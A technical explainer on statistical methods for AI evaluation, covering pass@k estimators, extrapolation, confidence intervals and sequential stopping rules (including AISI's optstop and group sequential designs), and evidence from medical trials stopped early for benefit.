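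### pass@k and pass^k

AI evaluators often report one of two predictions about k attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a single task. It suits a user who can check answers and keep a correct one. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts pass, which is pᵏ, and it suits a user who needs reliability. Hariri and colleagues credit pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools and talk to users.

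For a benchmark, the evaluator averages these values over the tasks. If every task has p = 0.5, pass@10 is 99.9% and pass^10 is 0.1%. For the mix of easy and hard tasks, which has the same average success rate, pass@10 is 94.6% and pass^10 is 5.4%. Differences in difficulty lower pass@k and raise pass^k, so an evaluator can't calculate either from the average success rate alone.

The standard estimate of pass@k comes from OpenAI's 2021 paper on its Codex model, according to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026). The evaluator makes n attempts, counts c passes and calculates:

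1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of all groups of k recorded attempts that contain only failures. With two passes in five attempts and k = 2, three of the ten pairs contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. *Beyond Pass@k* warns against setting n in the formula to the number of software tests applied to a single answer, since the tests are not independent attempts.

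*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the formula for a fixed number of runs. Every order of the same passes and failures is then equally likely, so a random group of k runs can stand in for the first k. If testing stops at the second pass, the last run is always a pass, so some orders are impossible. A better estimate is the share of possible orders in which the first k runs include a pass. For pass^k, it is the share in which the first k runs all pass.

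| Result | Standard pass@2 | Path-count pass@2 | Standard pass^2 | Path-count pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 of 4 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 2 of 5 | 7/10 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 0 |
| 1 of 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average at p = 0.5 | 0.806 | 0.750 | 0.377 | 0.250 |

The true values at p = 0.5 are 0.75 and 0.25, so the standard formula overestimates pass@2 by 0.056 and pass^2 by 0.127. Path counting also works for pass@3, pass@4 and pass@5, because the two-pass test never stops early without a pass. It doesn't work for pass^3, because the test stops before the third attempt if the first two pass. The only unbiased estimate of pass^3 based on the totals is 1 after 2 of 2, −1/2 after 2 of 3 and zero otherwise. This estimate averages exactly p³, but −1/2 is not a valid probability.

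These corrections remove bias but don't measure how uncertain an estimate is. *Position* (2025), a paper on error bars for small AI evaluations, recommends a hierarchical Bayesian model for pass@k on a whole benchmark. Hariri and colleagues prefer to compare posterior estimates of the success rate itself, because pass@k often ranks models inconsistently when there are few attempts.

### Predicting more attempts than the evaluator made

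With a fixed number of attempts n, pass@k has no unbiased estimator when k exceeds n. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) derives this from Kolmogorov's theorem, since pass@k is a polynomial of degree k in the success rate p. An evaluator who made ten attempts per task and wants pass@1000 has to assume something about how success rates vary across tasks.

If they follow a beta distribution, the prediction has a simple form, which *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives as a product. The expected share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is:

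β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

For large k, this share falls in proportion to 1/kᵅ, so it depends mainly on how many tasks have success rates near zero. When success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts. If every task had a success rate of 0.5, the share after ten attempts would be 0.1%.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) used this model in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* to predict pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000. Their data came from programming and mathematics problems and from attempts to make models comply with harmful requests. Each problem had 10,000 recorded attempts, so they could apply each method to a small sample and compare its predictions with the full record.

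They compared it with two simpler methods. One, which fits a straight line to log pass@k against log k and extends it, often predicted pass rates above 100%. The fit assumes that the estimates for different k are separate observations with equal errors, but they all come from the same attempts and their errors differ. The relationship may also be a straight line only at large k, which a small sample doesn't reach.

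The other method sorts the problems' observed pass rates into bins and fits a beta curve to the bins. It gives too many problems a pass rate near zero, and it consistently underestimated pass@k for large k. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the beta model directly to the counts of passes and attempts, which accounts for the uncertainty in each rate. Their predictions were the closest to the full record across the models and datasets they tested.

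They also changed how the attempts are divided among the problems. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest passes so far, and ties go to the one with the fewest attempts. This runs every problem until its first pass, then every problem until its second, and so on until the budget runs out. The observed pass rates are biased because this is a threshold rule, but they can still do the beta fit without modeling the rule, since each choice depends only on recorded results.

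In a simulation with 64 problems, 256 attempts and success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical errors in predicting pass@1000 were:

| Method | Equal attempts per problem | Extra attempts on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Beta model fitted to counts | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Beta curve fitted to bins | 17 points | 5 points |

This comparison favors the beta model, because an even spread is a beta distribution with α = β = 1. In another simulation, half of the problems had p = 0.3 and half were impossible. With the same number of attempts on every problem, the model couldn't distinguish impossible problems from very hard ones and overestimated pass@1000. Extra attempts on the unsolved problems quickly moved the prediction towards the true 50%.

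In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues also pool information across tasks to estimate pass@k from few attempts. They tested their methods on the programming benchmarks CodeContests, MBPP and HumanEval. Where many tasks had success rates near zero, they found it especially informative to use a model that allows some rates to be exactly zero, which a beta distribution doesn't allow.

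### Why a good fit can still predict badly

The beta curve for the mix of easy and hard tasks predicts that 18% of tasks will be unsolved after five attempts, close to the true 16%. But for 20 attempts it predicts 5.5%, far above the true 0.6%, because the curve includes tasks with success rates far below 0.2 and the benchmark has none.

More tasks would not necessarily reveal such an error. Suppose an evaluator makes one attempt per task and half of them pass. Every task may have p = 0.5, or half may always pass and half always fail. The two benchmarks produce identical records however many tasks there are, but pass@2 is 75% for one and 50% for the other. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove the general result. With n attempts per task, the counts determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, but usually leave pass@k uncertain for every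 k above n. (The two-pass test, despite stopping early, determines the same averages as five fixed attempts.)

They measured this uncertainty using public records of 10,000 attempts per task by two Llama 3 models. The table shows the share of tasks unsolved after 1,000 attempts, with the uncertainty ranges that would remain even with unlimited tasks of the same kinds.

| Benchmark and model | Full record | Range from 16 attempts per task | Range from 64 attempts per task |
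|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the beta model fitted to 64 attempts per task predicted that 0.001% of tasks would be unsolved after 1,000 attempts, which was about 200 times too low. Nearly all the remaining failures came from one problem, which the language model had solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. Every other problem had a success rate above 20%. On the other three sets, the beta model overestimated the unsolved share by 6% to 43% of its actual value.

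Singh and Singh don't reject such models, but they argue that evaluators should report the range the data allow alongside any forecast. The results of Kazdan and colleagues are good evidence that a beta distribution often works on benchmarks like the ones they tested, but weaker evidence for a new benchmark whose result could depend on a single very hard task. Running more attempts per task narrows this kind of uncertainty, while adding tasks alone does not.

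All these predictions also assume independent attempts with a constant p. Kazdan and colleagues exclude agents that learn from earlier failures and attackers who adapt their prompts. With 10,000 attempts per problem, they also couldn't check success rates below about 1 in 10,000, though developers with very large numbers of users may need to predict rarer events.

### Records with no passes

If all n attempts fail, the likelihood is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is highest at p = 0. Such a record can rule out high success rates but not low ones. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n straight failures would have a 5% chance:

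1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every attempt fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 45% after five attempts and 3% after 100, and for long tests it is close to 3/n. A result of 0 of 5 in the two-pass test is compatible with a system that passes two times in five. Even 100 failures are weak evidence about 1,000 further attempts, since a system with p = 0.03 would almost certainly pass at least one of them.

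The posterior mean depends heavily on the prior. After 100 failures and no passes, it is about 1% with a uniform prior and 0.1% with a beta prior whose α is 0.1 and β is 0.9. Results from other tasks can help in choosing a prior, but they can't show whether a particular unsolved task is impossible. In the CodeContests data, 87 of the 140 problems had no passes in 10,000 attempts. Singh and Singh calculate that 71.3% of problems would be unsolved after 1,000 attempts if those 87 success rates were exactly zero. Adding half a pass and half a failure to every problem's record lowers the figure to 67.8%.

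In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing a task into milestones that an agent must complete in order, so that evaluators of dangerous capabilities could learn more from failed attempts. The evaluator estimates the chance of completing each milestone after the previous one, then multiplies the estimates. If a task has two milestones with a 10% chance each, the success rate is 1%, and 100 full attempts would all fail 37% of the time. The typical error in the estimated success rate is 0.43 percentage points with 100 attempts at each milestone, compared with 1 point for 100 full attempts.

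Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested this method on ten tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They made 100 full attempts at each task and 100 at each milestone. When a full attempt counted as a pass only if the agent completed every milestone in order, the measured success rate was outside the method's 97.5% interval for one task. When only the final answer counted, it was outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated success because agents could reach the right answer by routes the milestones left out. The researchers had chosen tasks with a natural order of steps, so the error would probably be larger for open-ended work such as fixing a large program.

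Phuong and colleagues also proposed measuring how much help an agent needs. At each step the agent produces several possible continuations, ranked by the probability the model assigns them, and a human expert chooses the first useful one. Choosing the continuation at rank i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even the top-ranked choice halves the estimate, so an agent that needed no help on a ten-step task would get an estimate of about 0.1%, although it might succeed almost every time.

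Højmark and colleagues found that these expert-assisted estimates were too low for every task and had little correlation with the measured success rates. The models they tested are long out of date, but a more capable agent would not remove the errors, because they come from the methods' assumptions. Underestimates are especially risky in safety tests because they can make a dangerous capability look rarer than it is. Højmark and colleagues suggested adapting methods from the study of rare physical events, such as weighted ensemble sampling, which don't require a fixed list of milestones.

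## Error ranges and stopping rules for tests that end early

An estimate needs a range showing how far off it could be. This is usually a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true success rate p in at least 95% of repeated tests, whatever p is. For a fixed number of attempts, the standard exact method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, and *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the formulas. The lower limit is the value of p that gives a 2.5% chance of at least as many passes as were observed, and the upper limit is the value that gives a 2.5% chance of at most that many. For 3 passes in 10 attempts, the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.65.

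### How repeated looks break an interval

The 95% applies to an interval calculated once, after a number of attempts chosen in advance. Suppose p is 0.5, and an evaluator recalculates the interval after every attempt to see whether it excludes 0.5. With no failures, it takes six passes to exclude 0.5, giving an interval of 0.54 to 1. With one failure it takes eight passes, and with two failures it takes ten. Over 20 attempts, at least one of the intervals excludes 0.5 in 10.7% of tests, compared with 4.1% if the evaluator calculates the interval only once, after the 20th attempt.

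Benchmark rankings have the same problem on a larger scale. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and checked the standings 200 times. The ranges for the models' ranks should have been wrong in at most 5% of runs, but they contained at least one error in 30% to 51% of them. Each check adds another chance of error, and evaluators tend to stop when the ranking seems clear, even though it is often wrong at that point.

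Even if only the last interval is reported, it can still miss the true value too often. Lai and colleagues simulated tests on bell-curve data that ended when the running total got far from zero, or after 72 observations. When the true mean was zero, the standard 95% interval at the end excluded zero nearly 10% of the time. Woodroofe's correction, which shifts and rescales the usual statistic, reduced the miss rate to about 5%.

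Stopping when the interval is narrow enough is also unsafe. The textbook interval shrinks to a single point after two passes or two failures in two attempts. At p = 0.5, an evaluator who waits for a width below 0.1 would therefore stop after two attempts in half of all tests, each time with an interval that misses p. Better intervals and a minimum number of attempts make the error much smaller, but they don't guarantee the stated confidence level. *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion* (2013) criticizes earlier work by Franzén for assuming that a fixed-sample interval keeps its confidence level when testing stops based on the interval's width, which it calls a "fundamental flaw".

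### Exact intervals when testing stops at the r-th pass

An evaluator who knows the stopping rule can recalculate the interval from the probabilities of the results the rule allows. Suppose testing stops at the r-th pass, which comes on attempt n. Needing fewer attempts is a better result, so a result at least this good takes n attempts or fewer. This happens exactly when the first n attempts contain at least r passes. The lower limit is therefore the same as for r passes in a test fixed at n attempts.

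A result at least this poor takes n or more attempts, so the first n − 1 attempts contain at most r − 1 passes. The upper limit is therefore the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for r − 1 passes in n − 1 attempts. If the third pass comes on the tenth attempt, the interval is 0.07 to 0.60, compared with 0.07 to 0.65 for a fixed plan. The upper limit is lower because the last attempt was certain to be a pass, so it is no evidence of a high success rate. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) describes exact intervals for this rule and sets the upper limit to 1 if every attempt passed.

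### Why a cap calls for a ranking of results

With a fixed number of attempts, more passes are always better. When there is no cap, reaching the r-th pass sooner is always better. A capped test can end with different numbers of both passes and attempts, so the evaluator has to decide which results count as "at least this good" before calculating any limit. For the two-pass test the ranking is uncontroversial, from 2 of 2 down to 0 of 5, and it gives these 95% intervals:

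| Result | Fixed-plan interval | Exact interval for the two-pass test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.158 to 1 | 0.158 to 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.094 to 0.992 | 0.094 to 0.987 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.068 to 0.932 | 0.068 to 0.906 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.053 to 0.853 | 0.053 to 0.806 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.005 to 0.716 | 0.005 to 0.716 |
| 0 of 5 | 0 to 0.522 | 0 to 0.522 |

Every fixed-plan interval contains the exact interval. An evaluator who ignores this stopping rule therefore gets intervals that are slightly too wide but still valid, even though the observed pass rate is biased. This holds because the decision to stop depends on the number of passes, not on the interval.

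The coverage guarantee applies to all tests together, and it can fail completely for a reader who sees only the successful ones. If p is 0.05, only 2.3% of tests set to stop at two passes reach two, but all of those give intervals entirely above 0.05.

In other designs, the possible results have no obvious ranking. Suppose an evaluator stops after 10 attempts if at least seven have passed, and otherwise continues to 20. A result of 15 of 20 has a higher pass rate than 7 of 10, but 7 of 10 meets the threshold sooner. If higher pass rates rank first, the lower limit for 15 of 20 is 0.44. If earlier successes rank first, it is 0.35, because every test that stops at 10 attempts then counts as a better result. If the number of attempts were fixed at 20, the lower limit would be 0.51.

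Armitage calculated exact intervals for pass-fail tests numerically, and Siegmund later developed a method for bell-curve data based on a ranking of results. Tsiatis, Rosner and Mehta then extended Siegmund's method to common clinical trial designs, according to *Sequential nonparametrics and semiparametrics* (2008). *Accounting for Inconsistent Use of Covariate Adjustment in Group Sequential Trials* (2022) lists four rankings now in use: stage-wise, likelihood ratio, sample mean and score. The stage-wise ranking puts earlier successes first and orders results from the same stage by their test statistic, as *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) explains. This ranking is practical because the interval after an early success doesn't depend on when the later looks would have taken place. The choice of ranking can move an interval's limit by nearly 0.1, so the evaluator should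 make it before testing.

### Confidence sequences

All of these intervals require a stopping rule that the evaluator can write down and follow, but a confidence sequence does not. It gives an interval after every attempt, and the probability that all of them contain p is at least 95%. The evaluator can stop at any time, for any reason, and the last interval is still valid. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) traces the idea to Jean Ville's 1939 thesis and to Abraham Wald, who founded the field of sequential testing in the 1940s.

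One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a claimed success rate p₀. The gambler starts with one dollar and divides all of it between pass and fail before each attempt. The payouts are fair if the claim is true, so money on a pass is multiplied by 1/p₀ if the attempt passes, and money on a failure is multiplied by 1/(1 − p₀) if it fails. Suppose the gambler puts a fraction m on a pass. If the claim is true, the average change in wealth is a factor of:

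p₀ × m/p₀ + (1 − p₀) × (1 − m)/(1 − p₀) = m + (1 − m) = 1

So nobody can expect to profit from betting against a true claim. Ville's inequality, the result that *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) places at the core of nearly all such methods, follows from this. If the gambler quits on reaching 20 dollars, the average wealth on quitting is still at most one dollar. The chance of ever reaching 20 dollars can therefore be at most one in 20, because a larger chance would push the average above one. (The limit on misleading Bayes factors has the same basis.)

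The gambler still needs a way to choose m. A natural choice is the predicted chance of a pass under a uniform prior, (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s passes in n attempts. This has the same effect as averaging the likelihood over every possible p, so statisticians call it a mixture. Multiplying the changes together gives the gambler's wealth:

wealth = 1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, s) × p₀ˢ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ˢ]

The confidence sequence keeps every value p₀ against which the gambler has less than 20 dollars. The true p drops out only if the gambler reaches 20 dollars against it, which happens in at most 5% of tests, however long they last. The expression in square brackets is also the posterior density at p₀, so the interval contains every value whose posterior density is above 0.05. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) proves the general version, using the ratio of prior to posterior density.

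For 3 passes in 10 attempts, the condition is 1,320 × p³(1 − p)⁷ > 0.05, which holds from about 0.04 to 0.73. The fixed-plan interval was 0.07 to 0.65, so the confidence sequence is about a fifth wider. The extra width allows the evaluator to check the results after every attempt, stop when money runs out, or add ten more attempts because the first ten looked promising. Ruling out p = 0.5 now takes eight straight passes instead of six.

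The confidence sequence is wider than the fixed-plan interval, and the relative difference grows in long tests. For 300 passes in 1,000 attempts, the confidence sequence gives 0.250 to 0.353 and the fixed-plan interval gives 0.272 to 0.329. The confidence sequence would need about 3,500 attempts to become as narrow. An evaluator who is sure to make exactly 1,000 attempts and check the results only once should use the fixed-plan interval.

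The guarantee holds for any prior that doesn't depend on the data, by the theorem in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025). A poor prior makes the intervals wider but not invalid. A 95% credible interval is narrower (0.11 to 0.61 for 3 passes out of 10 with a uniform prior), but its 95% level depends on the prior being right.

### Wald's test gives verdicts, not estimates

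An evaluator who only needs to choose between two success rates, such as 0.4 and 0.6, can use Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Let α be the allowed chance of wrongly choosing 0.6, and β the allowed chance of wrongly choosing 0.4. The evaluator divides the likelihood of the results at 0.6 by their likelihood at 0.4, and chooses 0.6 if this ratio reaches (1 − β)/α or 0.4 if it falls to β/(1 − α). If α and β are both 5%, these limits are 19 and 1/19.

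Each pass multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each failure divides it by 1.5. A lead of seven passes gives a ratio of 17.1, which is short of the limit, and a lead of eight gives 25.6, so the test stops when passes lead or trail failures by eight. Because the ratio overshoots its limit, the actual error rate is 3.8%. If p is 0.4 or 0.6, the test takes 37 attempts on average, while a fixed plan with the same error rate needs nearly 80. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same two error rates needs fewer attempts on average when one of the two hypotheses is true.

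The test's record is much less useful for estimating p. Passes and failures always differ by eight at the end, so the observed pass rate is 0.5 plus or minus 4/n. If p is exactly 0.5, the observed rate is always wrong, and about half of such tests end within 48 attempts, with a rate at least 0.08 too high or too low. When a system is very good, the test ends too soon to measure how good it is. If p is 0.9, the test takes about ten attempts on average, and 43% of tests end at 8 of 8. The evaluator can then be almost certain that 0.6 describes the system better than 0.4, but even a fixed-plan interval for 8 of 8 runs from 0.63 to 1.

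This weakness doesn't matter if nobody needs an estimate. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) has a language model answer the same question many times and uses Wald's test to decide when the leading answer is unlikely to change. Scores from a separate reward model give some answers more weight than others. The paper also offers a rule based on betting, which stops when it can certify that one answer would have a majority. The reward model affects only how soon that rule stops, so a bad one can't invalidate the certificate. Answers certified early were correct 94.5% of the time, but a certificate shows only that the language model consistently prefers an answer, not that the answer is right.

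### Optstop and its two rules

Pilditch's optstop, the early-stopping tool from the UK AI Security Institute, is designed for estimation. It works on individual tasks, each with repeated attempts, and on groups of tasks, for which it uses a hierarchical model. At both levels, sampling normally stops when the credible interval, 97% by default, is narrow enough. The fallback criterion, stabilisation, stops sampling when a straight line fitted to the most recent interval widths is nearly flat and not becoming steeper. If neither criterion is met, the evaluation runs to its planned end.

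When the estimated success rate is below 1%, a safeguard multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target width of 0.05 is effectively 0.01. The safeguard also requires the slope to be five times flatter.

The validation covered three kinds of score (pass or fail, ordered grades and continuous scores) at three levels of performance. Each of the nine settings had about 200 tasks, with ten attempts per task. Pilditch ran all the attempts and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have removed 59% to 84% of the attempts for pass-fail scores, 57% to 92% for grades and 93% to 97% for continuous scores. Scores from the shortened and full runs differed by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. In a combined analysis of all nine settings, the estimated average effect of stopping early was 0.0003, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.003.

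This is good evidence that the later attempts rarely changed the score. But the comparison is with the full run, not the true success rate, so it can't reveal errors that both runs share, such as an unrepresentative set of tasks. One run per setting also can't show how often the intervals are right. Pilditch replayed each run with the tasks in 15 different orders, and all 90 intervals for pass-fail and continuous scores contained the full-run estimate. Since every replay used the same recorded results, Pilditch presents this as a check of precision, not coverage. All nine settings were also the same size, and AISI warns that leaner designs may save less.

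Another of Pilditch's simulations did use known success rates. Even without early stopping, the 94% credible intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and to the indirect way the model estimates the average. The second reason may account for nearly all of the gap. The intervals were for the average success rate on the tasks tested, but the simulation compared them with the average over all tasks that could have been drawn. Chance in the choice of tasks added as much variance in this simulation as chance in the attempts. An interval that allows only for chance in the attempts would then contain the average over all possible tasks about 82% of the time. An evaluator who wants to generalize beyond the 200 tasks should not assume that optstop's interval accounts for both sources of variance.

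### The data-dependent prior and the low-success test

A Bayesian may usually ignore the stopping rule, but only with a prior that is fixed in advance. For individual pass-fail tasks, optstop uses a beta distribution that depends on the results. With an observed pass rate of p̂ after n attempts, its two parameters are:

max(γp̂, 0.5) and max(γ(1 − p̂), 0.5), where γ = 2e^(−n/10)

After 2 of 2, the prior's parameters are 1.64 and 0.5, and the posterior mean is 0.88, compared with 0.75 for a uniform prior. The two passes count once as data and again in the prior. Pilditch acknowledges that this is not strictly a prior, but defends it by arguing that its influence has faded by the time a task's interval is narrow enough to stop testing.

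The default settings support that defense. Once n reaches 14, γ is below 0.5, so both of the prior's parameters equal 0.5 whatever the results were. A task that always passes needs nearly 60 attempts before its 97% interval is narrower than 0.05. With a looser target, such as 0.3, it could stop after about nine attempts, while the prior still depends on the results. The model for whole groups of tasks, which is used for the more important stopping decisions, has a fixed prior.

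Low success rates are a more serious concern. Pilditch simulated 2,000 attempts by a system with a success rate of about 1%, and 0.65% of the attempts passed. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 attempts and estimated 2.7%, about four times the pass rate over all 2,000. With the safeguard's factor of five, it stopped after 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. With larger factors, it used most of the 2,000 attempts and was only slightly more accurate.

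In this experiment, however, the safeguard applied whenever estimated performance was below 10%, not the default 1%. If the software compares the trigger with an estimate like 2.7%, the default would leave the safeguard off in the case it is meant for. An evaluator looking for rare dangerous successes should raise the trigger well above the success rate that matters.

The stabilisation rule has had even less testing at its default settings. Pilditch tested it with a slope limit 100 times looser than the default, and at that limit the rule removed 75% to 81% of the attempts regardless of the target width. At the default limit, the rule would not have ended any of the nine validation runs.

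### Scheduled looks and anytime guarantees

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) adapts group sequential methods from clinical trials. It uses a design by Stuart Pocock that applies the same stricter cutoff at every scheduled look. For ten looks and an overall error rate of 5%, a difference has to exceed about 2.56 standard errors instead of 1.96. The evaluator may stop at any look for any reason, including sufficient precision, a clear winner, or little chance of finding a useful difference.

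The method was tested on recorded results from 206 models that answer questions about images. Stopping when a model's score was known to within 2.5 points reduced testing by 80% compared with the full benchmark. A margin of 1.5 points still reduced it by about half. In 1,000 comparisons between pairs of leading models, the method separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55%. This comparison somewhat favors the sequential method, because it could continue to all 14,400 questions when two models were close. When models were less than 1.2 points apart, it typically used the whole benchmark without separating them.

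The guarantee applies to one model or one pair at a time. Arviv and colleagues did not correct for making many comparisons, so a ranking built from their pairwise results would contain errors more than 5% of the time. Khosravi and Huo provide this correction for rankings. They use a separate gambler for each ordered pair of models and discard a possible ranking when the gamblers who should lose if it were correct have won too much on average.

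*CELEUS* (2026), by Zhou and colleagues, uses confidence sequences, so the evaluator can check the results after every question. A smaller language model first predicts the score on each question in a large pool. The method favors questions with uncertain predictions, and weights each result based on the question's chance of selection so that the choice of questions doesn't bias the evidence. Gamblers bet against each possible score for the pool, as in the pass-fail case, and a final adjustment accounts for the pool being only a sample of all possible questions.

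Zhou and colleagues compared this with a standard confidence sequence that chooses questions at random. The table shows the median number of questions needed for a 95% interval 0.05 wide.

| Benchmark | Questions in the pool | Random choice | *CELEUS* | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News (topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 | 62% |

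These savings are relative to another method that allows unlimited looks. If the evaluator looked only once, a fixed sample of about 1,540 random questions would give a textbook interval of this width or less at any success rate. The method reduces the number of questions that need a correct answer or human judgment, but not the number of runs of the model being tested, because it uses that model's answers to the whole pool to choose questions. It therefore suits evaluations where grading is expensive and running the model is cheap, while the reverse is true of most tests of AI agents.

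In simulation, Zhou and colleagues' intervals missed the true value in 2.1% of tests, within the guaranteed limit of 5%. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed it in 16.1% of tests in the same setting. Zhou and colleagues chose that setting to expose a weakness in Cer-Eval, which groups the questions using the results collected so far and then calculates its intervals from the same results. The guarantee of *CELEUS* covers the interval but not the single score reported with it. That score is unbiased after a fixed number of questions, but may be biased when the results determine when testing stops.

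Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used earlier models' records to predict which questions a new model would answer correctly, and chose the questions that should narrow a confidence sequence fastest, but on some datasets choosing questions at random worked better. Their intervals remain valid when the predictions are poor, but shrink more slowly. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much*, a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, note that testing in stages can take longer from start to finish because each batch has to wait for the previous one.

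### Stopping on precision or on a threshold

A precision rule stops testing when the estimate of p is precise enough, and a threshold rule stops when it is clear whether p is above or below a limit. Arviv and colleagues combined the two. They dropped any model that was clearly below 60 points and measured the others to within 2 points. This used 30% of the full budget, compared with 50% for the precision rule alone. The 86 dropped models have only rough scores, which are probably too low on average because a model with an unlucky start was more likely to be dropped.

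The safe way to use a threshold is to apply it to the interval and not to the observed pass rate. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) follows this rule when checking whether a model's rate of false answers is acceptable. Sampling stops when the whole interval is on one side of the limit. (The interval formula in the paper is slightly too narrow to hold over unlimited attempts, but the uniform mixture above could replace it.)

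The number of attempts a threshold rule needs depends on how close p is to the limit. With the uniform mixture, showing that p is above 0.5 takes roughly a dozen attempts if p is 0.9, but more than a thousand if p is 0.55. Estimating p to within 0.025 by the textbook formula takes about 550 attempts at 0.9 and 1,500 at 0.55. A threshold rule therefore needs far fewer attempts than estimating p when a system is clearly good or clearly bad, but saves little in close cases.

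Precision rules also bias the observed pass rate, though in a different direction from pass thresholds. Intervals are narrowest near 0 and 1, so a test stops sooner if its observed pass rate happens to be close to either end. At p = 0.1, stopping when the textbook interval is 0.05 wide takes about 550 attempts and lowers the average pass rate by about 0.0014. Stopping at the 55th pass also takes about 550 attempts and raises the average by 0.0016. Precision rules seem safer in practice mainly because a narrow interval requires hundreds of attempts, while a pass threshold can be as low as two.

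For rare events, a threshold of passes is often the better choice. A margin of 0.025 is useless if p is 0.001, and a test using a precision rule can meet that margin without a single pass. Stopping at a set number of passes controls the relative error instead. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) studies the highest probability, guaranteed for every p, that an estimate is within a given factor of p. With Haldane's estimate and a threshold of 100 passes, the chance of being within a factor of 1.2 is about 93% when p is very small, and higher for larger p. If a cap ends the test before it reaches the threshold, the evaluator should report an upper limit for p.

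## How far published results have been distorted

To measure how far early stopping has distorted published results, researchers need a second estimate of the same quantity from tests that didn't stop early. Such an estimate is often available in medicine, because several teams may test the same treatment and only some stop early. It is rarely available for AI benchmarks, but for a few of them, the published details about human testers are enough to show where the headline figures come from.

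### Trials that stopped early for benefit

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early because a treatment looked effective with 424 that didn't. The trials covered 63 questions, each with at least one trial of both kinds. Clinical experts decided which trials were similar enough to compare, using copies with the results masked so that the results couldn't influence their choices.

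The relative risk is the share of treated patients who have a bad outcome, such as a heart attack, divided by the share of untreated patients who do. A value below 1 favors the treatment. For each question, Bassler and colleagues divided the relative risk in the trials that stopped early by the relative risk in the completed trials. This ratio averaged 0.71, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.77, and was 1 or lower for 55 of the 63 questions. So if a treatment cuts the risk by 20% in completed trials, the cut in trials that stopped early would typically be about 43%. For 39 of the questions, the completed trials together showed no statistically significant benefit.

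The gap depended strongly on how many patients had had the outcome, called an event, by the time the trial stopped.

| Events in the trial that stopped early | Ratio of relative risks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 | 0.56 to 0.77 |
| More than 500 | 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.96 |

A trial with few events can cross a stopping boundary only if the effect it measures is large. Suppose the boundary is a benefit of 2.8 standard errors. When events are rare and the two groups are of equal size, the standard error of the logarithm of the relative risk is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of events. A trial with 500 events can then stop at a relative risk of 0.78, but one with 66 events needs 0.50 or lower. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005), an earlier review of 143 trials that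 stopped early, found a median of 66 events and a median relative risk of 0.53. Three-quarters of those trials had fewer than 200 events.

A formal stopping rule did little by itself to reduce exaggeration. Effects were exaggerated somewhat less in the 69 of 91 trials that had planned one, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Bassler and colleagues allowed for the number of events. Rules seem to help mainly by making trials run longer. Neither blinding nor the order of publication made a detectable difference, though order might have mattered if early trials had recruited the patients most likely to benefit.

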